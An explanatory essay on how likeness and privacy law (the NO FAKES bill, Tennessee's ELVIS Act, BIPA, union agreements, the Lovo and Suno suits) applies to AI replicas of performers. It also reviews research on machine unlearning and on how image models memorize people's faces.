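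Works that the license covered could remain in use on its terms after it ends, so a studio would not have to recut a finished film. The provision names recordings, images, audiovisual works and transmissions, but not models. On a natural reading, the company could keep using an advertisement it made during the license, but would need new permission to publish more replicas from the adapter.

No provision in the bill expressly requires the company to delete the adapter. Tennessee law goes further, at least on paper, by allowing a court to order the destruction of infringing materials and of the "plates, molds, matrices, masters" and other articles used to reproduce them. The legislature wrote that list for merchandise in the 1980s, but an adapter performs the same function as a mold. Extending the list to the weights of a general model would be much more controversial, since they produce so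 much besides the person's likeness.

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has negotiated more detailed terms than legislators have written. Its 2023 agreement required film and television studios to get clear consent for a digital replica and to give a reasonably specific description of how they would use it. A January 2024 agreement with Replica Studios, a voice company, let performers opt out of the continued use of their voices in new works.

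The video game agreement that members ratified in July 2025, after a strike of more than 10 months, lets performers suspend their consent to generating new material during a strike. Without this right, an employer could use striking performers' voices to keep producing dialogue for a game. The right is temporary, and it does not cover finished recordings or deletion of the voice model. But a company can comply by not running a replica it controls, without altering shared model weights.

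The NO FAKES bill's time limits and its requirements for signatures and descriptions wouldn't apply to a license governed by a union agreement that addresses digital replicas; the union's terms would apply instead. An actor with a strong union might gain from this exemption, but one whose union accepted a vague or very long license would lose the bill's minimum protection.

### Suits over training as well as output

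Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors, tested several of these theories in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. They had sold recordings on the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. According to their complaint, the buyers worked for Lovo, an AI voice company, and assured Lehrman that his would be used only for academic research. Sage understood that she was recording test scripts for radio ads. Lovo then sold clones of both voices under invented names.

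In July 2025 a federal judge let some of their claims go ahead. The contract claims survived because the messages on Fiverr could amount to an agreement limiting the use of the recordings. The claims under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent, also survived because the judge read the law broadly enough to cover a digital clone. The actors could also pursue claims that Lovo had misled consumers about its rights to the voices.

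Copyright helped the actors much less. It protects a recording but not the voice in it, and it lets others make a new recording that imitates the old one. The judge therefore rejected the claim that the clones' output infringed the actors' copyrights. The judge also dismissed the claim about training because the complaint didn't adequately explain how the training infringed, but allowed the actors to try again. A narrower claim over Lovo's use of Sage's original recordings survived.

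The ruling concerned only whether the claims were legally plausible, but it shows a practical advantage of contracts over likeness law. A promise such as "for research only" limits what a company may do with a recording from the moment the company receives it, so the performer can object to the training as well as to the clone. A person whose recordings a company scraped from the web has no such promise to enforce.

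The suit against Suno, a company whose software generates songs from text, targets the trained model without relying on a contract. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on August 31, the musicians Jason Isbell, David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle argue that Suno trained its models to use musicians' names as a "retrieval key". When they entered only a musician's name, Suno returned a song, a description and a picture that seemed to refer to that musician. They conclude that the model stores musicians' identifying traits in a form that the name can activate. The complaint presents this learned name link as a violation of the right of publicity. The plaintiffs don't claim to own a musical genre, as FindLaw points out, and their case doesn't depend on Suno reproducing any particular recording.

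The plaintiffs' examples vary in strength. Prompting with the name "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz with a saxophone, illustrated with palm trees. This is good evidence that the system associates the name with a saxophonist from Florida, but weak evidence that it imitates his playing. For the blues musician Buddy Guy, the complaint describes vocals that resemble his in timbre, register and phrasing. This is closer to a digital replica, and an independent comparison of the voices could test the claimed resemblance.

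Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, describes the expanded complaint of November 24, which has 20 plaintiffs, including The Chicks and the estates of Willie Colón and Sam Moore. The complaint relies on publicity laws in 14 states and Puerto Rico. The new plaintiffs were added in response to Suno's argument that the first four couldn't sue under the laws of states where they didn't live. The next day, the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss in light of the new filing. That apparently means only that the motion addressed an outdated complaint, and Suno can still challenge the new one.

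The expanded complaint also covers Suno's latest model, v6, which the company says it built from scratch using only licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that a record label can license a recording without having the right to license the performer's identity. They allege that v6 still accepts their names and produces accordion-led folk-punk for Franz Nicolay and trombone salsa for Colón. Suno says its current models convert an artist's name into a general description of musical characteristics.

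If Suno is right, the link between Nicolay's name and his style may lie in a component trained on text about him, while the component that generates the music was never trained on his recordings. Removing his recordings from the training data wouldn't break that link, but refusing prompts that contain his name would. The court may then have to decide whether converting his name into "accordion-led folk-punk" exploits his identity or merely uses public knowledge about a musician. If the plaintiffs win on that point, a company could be liable for a model that contains nothing of the performer's voice.

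The plaintiffs' other theory concerns training directly. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a company to get written permission before collecting a person's voiceprint or a scan of their facial geometry, and to publish a schedule for destroying such data. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, the musicians allege that Suno computed and stored measurements of singers' voices, including pitch contours and breath. They argue that these data are voiceprints because, at this scale, they allow a model to match an unidentified voice to its singer.

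*Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025), filed by the Chicago law firm Loevy, combined biometric and publicity claims against Suno. In May 2026, a group of journalists and audiobook narrators brought similar biometric claims against Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, ElevenLabs and others, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. Those suits concern building voice models from recordings, whether or not anyone later clones a plaintiff's voice.

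BIPA's reach over speech models depends on what counts as a voiceprint. Any speech model has to measure pitch and timbre to learn how people talk. If a court treats those measurements alone as voiceprints, developers will need written permission from every Illinois speaker in their data. If the measurements must be capable of identifying someone, plaintiffs will need technical evidence about what the company's system stored. The first reading would make BIPA the strongest American law on voice training data, so companies will probably oppose it strongly.

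### The free speech objections

A right to control one's likeness can conflict with other people's right to portray real life. In 2018 a California appeals court dismissed Olivia de Havilland's suit over a television drama in which another actress played her, ruling that the producers hadn't needed her permission. Critics of replica laws can reasonably ask why a filmmaker should need permission to create the same portrayal with software instead of makeup.

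One answer is that a replica can take a performer's work as well as tell their story. In 1977 the Supreme Court let Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, sue a television station that had broadcast his entire act, partly because people who could watch it at home had less reason to pay to see it. An actor whose replica appears in a film has a similar complaint. But this argument is much weaker against a short parody, or for a private person with no performances to sell. In those cases, the better argument is that a realistic fake makes someone appear to have said or done something they didn't.

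The exclusions in the NO FAKES bill are meant to separate these cases. They cover news, commentary, satire and parody, along with documentaries and biographical works that include some fiction. The exclusion for biographical works does not apply if the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. None of the exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Roll Call reports that at the June vote, senators from both parties, including Cruz, Mike Lee and Alex Padilla, still had concerns about the bill's effect on speech.

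NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued that the NO FAKES Act would encourage platforms to remove lawful material and that its procedure for contesting removals was unworkable. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work, so deleting a doubtful video is usually the safer choice. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Blackburn's office, presents the procedure for contesting removals as a protection for speech. The bill also makes people who send false notices liable for at least $25,000 each.

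The procedure nonetheless favors the complainant, who needs only a signature, the relevant details and a statement of good-faith belief. The person who posted the video must sign before a notary, swear that the removal was a mistake and accept the jurisdiction of a US court. Even then the platform may choose not to restore the video, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days, which is long enough to make a political parody useless. The NetChoice objection therefore seems strong against the removal procedure, but it has little force against liability for selling an adapter meant to fake one particular person.

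A service that blocks every request naming the actor also refuses satire and biography that the law allows. The NO FAKES bill doesn't require such a broad block, but a cautious company may prefer one because it can't know what a user will do with a picture of the actor's face.

### What the actor could enforce

Suppose the actor lives in Tennessee, the license has validly ended, and the actor has written to the company to say so. Under the ELVIS Act, the company could no longer use the actor's face in a new advertisement. It would also take a serious risk by continuing to offer the adapter, since the letter proves the company knows it lacks permission. Advertisements made during the license could probably keep running if the contract allowed it.

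Likeness law mostly doesn't reach the general models. The company didn't build them primarily to produce the actor's likeness, so the rule on tools is unlikely to apply, and the ELVIS Act doesn't expressly require retraining. The company also wouldn't have to recall the version it published. The actor could sue people who knowingly publish fakes made with that version, or who distribute adapters for it, but would first have to find them.

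Likeness law gives the actor more help when a stranger uploads a reference photograph. The stranger is liable for publishing the result, regardless of which model made it or what its training data contained. Likeness law does not cover purely private use, and the GDPR may not either.

If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act next year, its limit on license terms wouldn't free the actor from an existing contract. The liability rules would apply to licensed conduct only if the contract was signed after enactment. The bill would leave existing state laws on replicas in place, including Tennessee's and California's.

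An actor in Illinois could add a claim under BIPA if the company had computed a face template or voiceprint without written permission. But the same law complicates blocking, because the company would probably need the actor's written permission to keep the identity embedding its filter uses. BIPA also requires the company to destroy biometric data once the data's original purpose has been served, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The actor might therefore have to contact the company every few years to keep the block in force.

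## What theory says about removing a person's data

A regulator that wants the actor removed from a model needs a way to tell whether the company has succeeded. Computer scientists consider the removal successful if the altered model is indistinguishable from one the company could have trained in the same way without the actor's data. Methods that aim for this result are called machine unlearning.

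### What counts as removed

Training starts from random numbers and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares the whole range of models that a procedure might produce, rather than two particular sets of weights. It defines unlearning as exact if training on the actor's data and then removing it is as likely to produce each possible model as training without it.

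Retraining without the data meets this definition automatically. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, notes that the only known way to unlearn exactly in "non-convex" models is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch. These models include modern image and voice generators.

Approximate unlearning is cheaper and allows a small difference:

$$\Pr[A(D\setminus S)\in R]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D),S,D)\in R]+\delta$$

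$D$ is the full training set, and $S$ is the forget set, the items to remove. $A$ is the training procedure, so $A(D\setminus S)$ is a model retrained without those items. $U$ is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model $A(D)$. $R$ is any set of possible weights, such as all those that let the model draw the actor's face from the name. The inequality must also hold with the two probabilities swapped.

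$\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small extra allowance. If both are zero, the unlearning is exact. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If a retrained model would then have a 1% chance of being able to draw the actor, the unlearned model may have a chance of up to about 1.1%, plus $\delta$.

The same arithmetic can work against the actor, because the definition only requires the unlearned model to match the retrained one. Suppose fan photographs give the retrained model a 99% chance of being able to draw the face, and so a 1% chance of being unable to. The unlearned model's chance of being unable to can be only slightly higher, at about 1.1% plus $\delta$, so it will almost certainly still be able to draw the face.

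*Descent-to-Delete* (2020), an early source of the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ definition, distinguishes between a guarantee that covers only the model a company publishes and a stronger one that also covers the model it keeps. Under the weaker form, the company can keep a secret version that fails the test, as long as it adds enough noise before publishing. The GDPR also covers data a company holds internally, so an actor relying on the GDPR would need the stronger form.

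Differential privacy is a way of training that limits how much any one example can affect the result. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model trained this way already meets the approximate definition for any single example, with no further work. But the standard guarantee weakens with each additional example. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per photograph, the total for the actor's 300 portraits is 30. The guarantee then allows the portraits to change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion, which is too loose a limit to be useful.

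### Retraining only the affected parts

Training Llama 2 70B, a language model Meta released in 2023, took about 1.7 million hours of computing on high-end graphics chips, according to *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024). No company will repeat that much training each time someone withdraws consent.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed preparing for deletion before training starts, with a design called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The company divides its training data into shards, with each picture in only one, and trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information. Within each shard, the company adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the model's weights before each new slice. When the system is in use, it combines the models' answers, in the simplest case by majority vote.

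To remove one photograph, the company finds the shard that contains it, goes back to the last copy of that shard's model saved before training reached the photograph's slice, and retrains from there. It can leave the other models alone because they never used the photograph. The result is exact, and with 20 shards, retraining one shard takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Starting from the saved copy reduces that remaining computation by up to a third on average.

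The savings shrink quickly when a person's pictures are scattered. Suppose the company used only 30 of the actor's photographs and assigned them to 20 shards at random. Each photograph has a 95% chance of missing any particular shard, so the number of shards that need retraining is, on average:

$$20\times(1-0.95^{30})\approx 15.7$$

The company would have to retrain about 16 of its 20 models. The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of pictures, and for a system with 1,000 shards. The last row covers the 300 licensed portraits plus the 2,000 captioned web pictures from the earlier example.

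| Scattered pictures to remove | Shards to retrain, of 20 | Shards to retrain, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 | 15.7 | 30 |
| 50 | 18.5 | 49 |
| 300 | 20 | 259 |
| 2,300 | 20 | 900 |

If 50 strangers each ask the company to remove one picture and it handles the requests together, it still has to retrain about 92% of the system.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when a batch has fewer than about three removal requests for every shard. They weren't too worried about this limit, because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggested that people would ask for the removal of about one item in a million. But in a collection of five billion pictures, that rate would mean 5,000 requests, and a company that handled them in one batch would need more than 1,600 shards to save any time.

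One fix is to keep each person's pictures together. If all 300 licensed portraits are in one shard, the company retrains only one model in 20. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a version that groups people who are likely to ask for deletion. On photographs of house numbers, it reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.4%. Grouping would work well for licensed performers, whom the company can list by name. Grouping the web pictures is harder because the company would have to identify the actor in them before training. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) adds that when shards are sorted by subject, each model becomes biased towards the subject of its shard.

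Using more shards can reduce accuracy, because each model then learns from less data. In the original experiments, 20 shards with 50 slices each made deletion 4.63 times faster for a model trained on shopping records and 2.45 times faster for one trained on the house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the same setup made deletion only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photographs whose correct category was among the system's top five guesses fell by more than 19 percentage points.

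All of those systems sort inputs into categories. Generative models raise further difficulties:

- A company can't convert a finished model. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a model has to be trained this way from the start.
- Twenty classifiers can vote on a label, but twenty image generators can't settle on a picture by majority vote. *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that developers can train diffusion models on separate shards and use them together. One of its demonstrations combined a model of birds with a model of cars, which is a long way from a general image generator.
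- The company has to train, store and run all the models. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the overhead prohibitive for large language models, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to make models forget, concludes that the choice between many weak shards and a few expensive ones limits how far the method can scale.

*FlexOlmo* (2025) is a partial counterexample. This language model has 37 billion weights, split between a public component and seven others. The developers trained each of the seven separately on one simulated owner's private data, so an owner who withdraws can have their component removed. This shows separation is possible at a fairly large scale, but each removable component is meant for a large data owner, such as a publisher, and all of them start from the same public model. If the actor's fan photographs went into the public part of an image generator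 built this way, the company would have to retrain everything.

Newer versions of SISA still have the problem of scattered data. *IDSISA* (2026) uses the models unaffected by a deletion request to help retrain the affected ones. When a request affects every shard, no unaffected models remain, so the method retrains them all from scratch.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's exactness assumes that people's requests don't depend on what the model has produced. This assumption is a particular problem for likenesses, because many people will object only after seeing a picture of themselves. Their requests then depend on the earlier models, including how the company happened to divide the data, and the remaining system may no longer match a freshly trained one. The paper shows that a company can restore a guarantee by choosing each shard independently of the others, so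 that one photograph may end up in several shards or in none.

The actor's adapter has none of these problems. It is in effect a shard containing only one person's data, and the general model's weights never depended on it. Deleting the adapter file exactly undoes the adapter's training, but not what the general model learned from the same photographs.

### Replaying a recorded run

SISA changes how the company builds the model. Another approach keeps an ordinary model and records its training so precisely that the company can run it again with some of the data missing. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built such a system for language models. It needs the following records:

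- the order in which training used the examples, with an identifier for each
- the random seed and learning rate for each small batch, and the points at which the weights changed
- a saved copy of the model from before the first use of the data to be removed, including the internal state of the program that adjusts the weights
- the same software and hardware settings as in the original run

After a deletion request, the system goes back to the saved copy of the model and repeats the training from there, replacing each deleted example with a blank one that has no effect on the training. In a test on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, X removed a random 5% of the training examples. The resulting model matched a separately run reference bit for bit in all 2,775,208,960 weights.

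This kind of exactness is stricter and narrower than the one Bourtoule and colleagues defined, because the reference is the original training run with the deleted examples blanked out. When X dropped the examples from a smaller model's training and packed the rest together, the weights differed from those of the blanked-out run, although both runs used the same remaining data. So "the model trained without the actor" doesn't refer to one set of weights, and a company that promises it should specify which procedure it means.

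The records take up less than 0.04% as much space as one saved copy of the 2.8-billion-weight model. But the replay saved almost no time, taking 3,136 seconds compared with 3,183 for the original run. As with SISA, this is because one of a person's randomly scattered examples probably appeared early, and everything after it has to be repeated. For $m$ scattered examples in a single pass through the data, the company must repeat about $m/(m+1)$ of the run on average, even if it has a saved copy from every point. That is half the run for one photograph and 99.7% for the actor's 300. Replay saves much more time if the data came late. In one test on the smaller model, removing a block of examples from late in the run meant repeating only 41% of the steps.

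A company could therefore train on its licensed portraits of the actor last, so that removing them would take the least computation. It couldn't do this for pictures of the actor that it hasn't identified.

X's experiments used a single graphics chip and covered only further training of existing models. A model would keep anything it had learned about a person before the recording began. The log also keeps an identifier for every deleted example, so X recommends using pseudonyms in case an identifier reveals who the person was.

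### Removing the photographs but not the face

Even if the company solves all of these problems and removes the 300 licensed portraits exactly, the model may still draw the actor. Bogen and colleagues base much of their criticism of unlearning on this difference between removing data and preventing outputs.

Their argument starts from the fact that a company can delete separate items from a training set, such as one photograph. But a generative model is useful because it combines what it has learned from many items into things that none of them contained. Deleting one item doesn't remove a pattern learned from many, and it's often unclear which set of items would have to be deleted. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model retrained without a particular phone number. It may still produce that number because it has learned from others what phone numbers look like.

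Even after a company removes all of a person's data, its model can infer information about them from details a user supplies. If the model has learned about the health of many similar people, a user who types in the person's age and address may get a correct guess about their health. Similarly, a user can supply a reference image of someone's face, and the company can't prevent this by removing training data.

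Conversely, a filter can stop every picture of the actor without changing the weights, but that wouldn't satisfy a law that required removal from the weights.

Triantafillou and colleagues define the distinction mathematically. Let $S$ be the actor's 300 licensed portraits and $S^{\text{full}}$ every picture of the actor in the training data. Removing $S$ means making the model match one trained on everything else, including the fan photographs. Removing the actor as a concept means making it match one trained without $S^{\text{full}}$. Since the 2,000 web pictures are probably enough to teach the model the face, correctly removing $S$ may leave the weights almost unchanged. The company could then truthfully report success even if its model produced the same pictures as before.

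A memorized publicity still is a better candidate for removal, since the model can reproduce it only because it was in the training data. But if a hundred websites posted the same still, the company has to remove all hundred copies, because removing one would change very little.

Researchers disagree about which of these promises to call "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of listed items "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing listed items. So a company that says it has "unlearned" the actor could mean either kind of removal, and the actor should ask which pictures it removed.

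One possible reply to Bogen and colleagues is that the actor may not mind what the model can draw. Someone who objects to a company profiting from their portraits without permission gets what they want when the company stops using the portraits. Bogen and colleagues accept this for people whose complaint is about consent, provided the remaining data were used with proper consent. That condition fails here because the actor never agreed to the use of the web pictures, even if the photographers did.

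A better reply is to remove $S^{\text{full}}$. A face is a much clearer target than a cartoon character or an artistic style because identity embeddings provide a measurable, if imperfect, test of who is in a picture. The company may not need to find every photograph. If it found 90% of the actor's 2,300 pictures, 230 would remain, just under the lowest threshold that Verma and colleagues estimated for a recognizable likeness.

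But that threshold is only a rough estimate for older models, and a single memorized photograph can survive no matter how few others remain. The search would also require running face recognition on everyone in the collection, which the CNIL would probably consider too intrusive.

The company would also have to decide what counts as a picture of the actor. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover family photographs, or photographs with the person in the background. The actor also appears in film stills in heavy makeup and in group shots from premieres. If the company removes all of these, it also removes pictures that other people may want to keep in. If it removes only solo portraits, the remaining pictures may be enough to preserve the link.

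Bogen and colleagues are right that removal guarantees nothing about outputs, and *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) warns that a language model may reveal information about a deleted item even after unlearning. But Bogen and colleagues don't show how often this happens, and they accept that removal may make similar outputs less likely. For a moderately known actor, the reduction could be large if the company can find most of their pictures.

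### When deletion exposes other people

So far, the ideal has been a model retrained without the actor's data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even this ideal can harm people who never asked for their data to be removed.

The paper's simplest example uses a median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose five actors tell a union their daily fees ($100, $200, $300, $400 and $500), and the union publishes the median, $300. The actor who earns $500 then asks for deletion. The union recalculates from the remaining four fees and publishes $200, because the paper's rule for an even number of values is to take the lower of the two middle ones. The union has now revealed the fee of another actor, who did not ask for deletion.

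Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result that doesn't rely on publishing an exact median, which was arguably never very private. They construct a task that a system can perform once with differential privacy, so that its answer reveals little about anyone. The dataset includes some marker records that belong to an attacker, and the number of markers determines which group of questions about the other records the system must answer. Each time the attacker has had enough markers deleted, perfect retraining forces the system to answer a new group. Together, the answers let the attacker reconstruct almost the entire dataset, using very few markers compared with the number of people exposed.

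The proof shows that "as if the data had never been there" is not a complete definition of privacy, although the task is artificial and the proof doesn't show that anyone could do this to an image generator. The risk arises when someone can see the model both before and after a deletion, which is easy when a company publishes its weights. The person who leaves is at risk too. If a union published the sum of its members' fees before and after one of them left, anyone could work out that member's fee by subtracting one figure from the other. Someone who kept the early version of the actor's model could similarly look for what had changed in the next one. Grouping many requests into one retraining run, as the CNIL allows, would probably help by giving an attacker fewer versions to compare.

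Cohen and colleagues propose an additional requirement they call "undeleted-safe". An observer who sees every updated result should learn nothing about the remaining people beyond what the original result and the deleted data reveal. A published sum meets this requirement because anyone who knows the old sum and the deleted value can calculate the new one, but an exact median does not.

The requirement can't replace the usual definition of unlearning. A system that publishes one result and then ignores every deletion request also meets the requirement, since its later outputs reveal nothing new. The actor needs a guarantee that the company removes the data, and the other people in the dataset need a guarantee about what the removal reveals.

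### What the proofs leave open

If a company correctly follows an exact method, such as SISA or retraining from scratch, the listed items have no influence on the new weights, however large the model is. The actor still has to trust that the company followed the procedure, because the weights alone aren't enough to prove it.

The theory of approximate methods is much weaker. In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of open problems in statistics, Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026) report that most proofs cover models with few weights relative to the amount of data, and "convex" training problems, where training can't get stuck on a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. Large generators have billions of weights, and their training problems aren't convex. A few recent papers have begun to study harder cases, but the review calls the fundamental limits of unlearning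 "largely unknown".

The simplest approximate method is to add enough random noise to the finished weights to hide the influence of the deleted data. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) calls this theoretically sound but says it often performs poorly. The theory does not rule out a method that needs little computation, comes with a proof, and leaves a large image generator usable. Such a method would change the actor's position considerably.

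Even then, someone would have to decide what value of $\varepsilon$ is good enough. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an outcome can be 2.7 times as likely in the unlearned model as in a retrained one. Whether that counts as erasure is a legal question, and the EDPB's test of an "insignificant" likelihood doesn't settle it. The company also can't use a theorem to work out how many of the actor's web pictures it has to find before prompting the model with the name stops producing the face, because that depends on what the particular model retained from them.

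## Measurements of what models remember about people

Researchers can find out some of what a model retained about a person by prompting it and comparing the output with real photographs or text. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion produced a nearly exact copy of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz's Wikipedia profile picture when given her name. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable picture of him that didn't closely match any photograph in the training data.

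The Lotz picture is a memorized photograph, while the Obama picture comes from a learned link between a name and a face. When a language model states a fact, such as a date of birth, it may have memorized one page that contained the date, learned it from hundreds of differently worded pages, or guessed. Evidence of one of these doesn't establish the others, and a company would need to remove different data in each case.

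### Near-copies of training pictures

To look for near-copies, Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Pictures made from the same caption normally differ because each starts from different noise, so if at least 10 of the 500 were almost identical, the researchers suspected a copy and checked the training data. They confirmed 94 copies using a strict measure of pixel differences, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. In 58% of the extracted pictures, the main subject was a recognizable person.

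The 94 copies amount to about one caption in 3,700, even among the pictures most at risk. Imagen copied a larger share in the same test, reproducing 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures. The choice of captions may explain part of the gap, since the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of duplicates. But Imagen also copied more when Nasr and colleagues tried the most unusual pictures in each dataset. It reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

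Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a looser definition of copying, under which a new picture counts as a copy even if it takes only one object or background from a training image. They generated 9,000 pictures from randomly chosen captions. About 170, or 1.88%, scored above the similarity level at which the researchers saw a lot of copying. They could search only 12 million training pictures, less than 0.6% of the total, so the true rate was probably higher. None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption had prompted it. A company that tests each licensed portrait only with its own caption could therefore miss a copy that a different prompt produces.

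Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't fully prevent memorization. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4. Some were "template verbatims", which reproduce a training picture largely intact but can be matched to it only after masking, and these appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, describe a likely source, which is online shops pasting many different artworks onto the same photograph of a room. A film poster with its title translated for each country could likewise lead a model to memorize the picture of the actor on it.

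### What makes copying more likely

Repetition is the best-documented cause of memorization. *TACO* (2026) explains that a picture that appears many times has more influence on training. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates, but the researchers had deliberately searched among heavily duplicated pictures. Somepalli and colleagues instead generated pictures from random captions. The training pictures that the outputs matched most closely appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 times for a random picture.

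A model can also copy pictures that appear only once in its training data, if it trains on them for long enough. When Somepalli and colleagues trained small models on 300 or 3,000 celebrity portraits, both produced copies, though the model trained on 3,000 did so less often. A model trained on the full collection of about 30,000 produced similar faces but no exact copies. Copying depends on how often a model trains on the same picture. Somepalli and colleagues point out that repeating every picture 1,000 times would therefore make no difference if the total amount of training stayed the same.

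Sharma and Martiniani summarize a 2025 result by Bonnaire and colleagues about when, during training, a diffusion model begins to produce good pictures and when it begins to copy. As the dataset grows, good pictures appear at about the same point in training, but copying begins later, in proportion to the dataset's size. Developers can therefore reduce copying by stopping training between the two points. That should protect most pictures, but the model may start copying a publicity still much earlier if it appears a hundred times in the dataset.

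Distinctive captions also matter because they give the model a specific phrase to associate with a picture. When Somepalli and colleagues added the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, about 20% of the generated images contained the same sofa. A film still captioned with an unusual title is probably more at risk of being memorized than one captioned "portrait of an actor".

Larger models seem to copy more, but the evidence from image models is less clear. Imagen, with 2 billion weights, copied at a higher rate than the tested version of Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million. Nasr and colleagues attribute this mainly to Imagen's size, but Imagen also trained for longer on a smaller dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

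### How many photographs a name link needs

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, revised their earlier estimates of how many photographs a model needs before it can produce someone's face from their name. They call this number the imitation threshold.

To count each person's photographs, they searched the captions for the name and used face recognition to discard pictures that didn't show the person. On average, only 60% did. They then sorted the people by number of photographs and used an algorithm to find where the likeness of the generated faces suddenly increased. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with random subsets of people and averaged the results:

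| Model | Captioned pictures in training data | Threshold for celebrities | Threshold for politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 |

The largest dataset has about 15 times as many pictures as the smallest, but its thresholds are slightly lower. This suggests that adding billions of pictures of other people does little to weaken the link between a name and a face, although the models also differ in other ways. Politicians may have lower thresholds than celebrities because more of their photographs show them alone. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, Verma and colleagues found about twice as many solo photographs of politicians as of celebrities.

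The final version of the study adds a direct test that the first version lacked. Verma and colleagues trained models on new people and styles, varying the number of pictures, and got thresholds within 10% of their estimates. This makes the method more credible, but the thresholds are still less precise than they appear in the table. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the paper also reports the threshold as 399 plus or minus 85.

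The thresholds also describe a whole group, so the actor can't use them to work out how many photographs of their own face are too many. In the first version of the study, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgments of likeness agreed with the estimated threshold in 82.5% of cases. Verma and colleagues concluded at the time that models can't imitate anyone who appears fewer than 200 times. That claim is too strong, because the threshold didn't match the raters' judgments in about one case in six.

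In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent image models, two versions each of SDXL and FLUX.1. For each of 1,269 people with Wikipedia articles, they generated four pictures from the person's name and compared them with the person's Wikipedia photograph. More famous people, as measured by page views, tended to get better likenesses. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.53, where 1 would be perfect.

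They also tried slightly altered names, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When a model has linked a name to a face, it tends to produce the same face every time. Otherwise it invents various faces that seem to suit the name. Using this difference, a simple program could tell real names from altered ones with 79% accuracy for the base version of SDXL, and 90% for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, it did about as well as guessing on all four models.

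The FLUX models produced much weaker likenesses than SDXL. For the comedian Casey Wilson, both versions of SDXL scored above 0.37 for similarity to the real face, and both versions of FLUX scored below 0.07. Alper and colleagues mention speculation among users that FLUX's developers rewrote the captions or removed people's names from them. If so, a model could have trained on thousands of photographs of a person without learning to link the face to the name. Prompting with a name only tests for that link, so a weak likeness doesn't show that the company left the person's photographs out of training.

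Researchers have measured much less in video and voice models. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small add-ons for the video model CogVideoX-2b on one clip each. As training continued, the output first took on the clip's general character and then became a copy. The clips showed things like waves and a spinning top, so the experiment indicates how copying develops, but not how often an ordinary video model copies a person.

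*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) speculates that leaving a speaker out of training may not completely remove information about their voice, because modern speech models learn so much about how voices vary. This is consistent with the fact that these models can clone unfamiliar voices from short recordings.

### Passages and facts in language models

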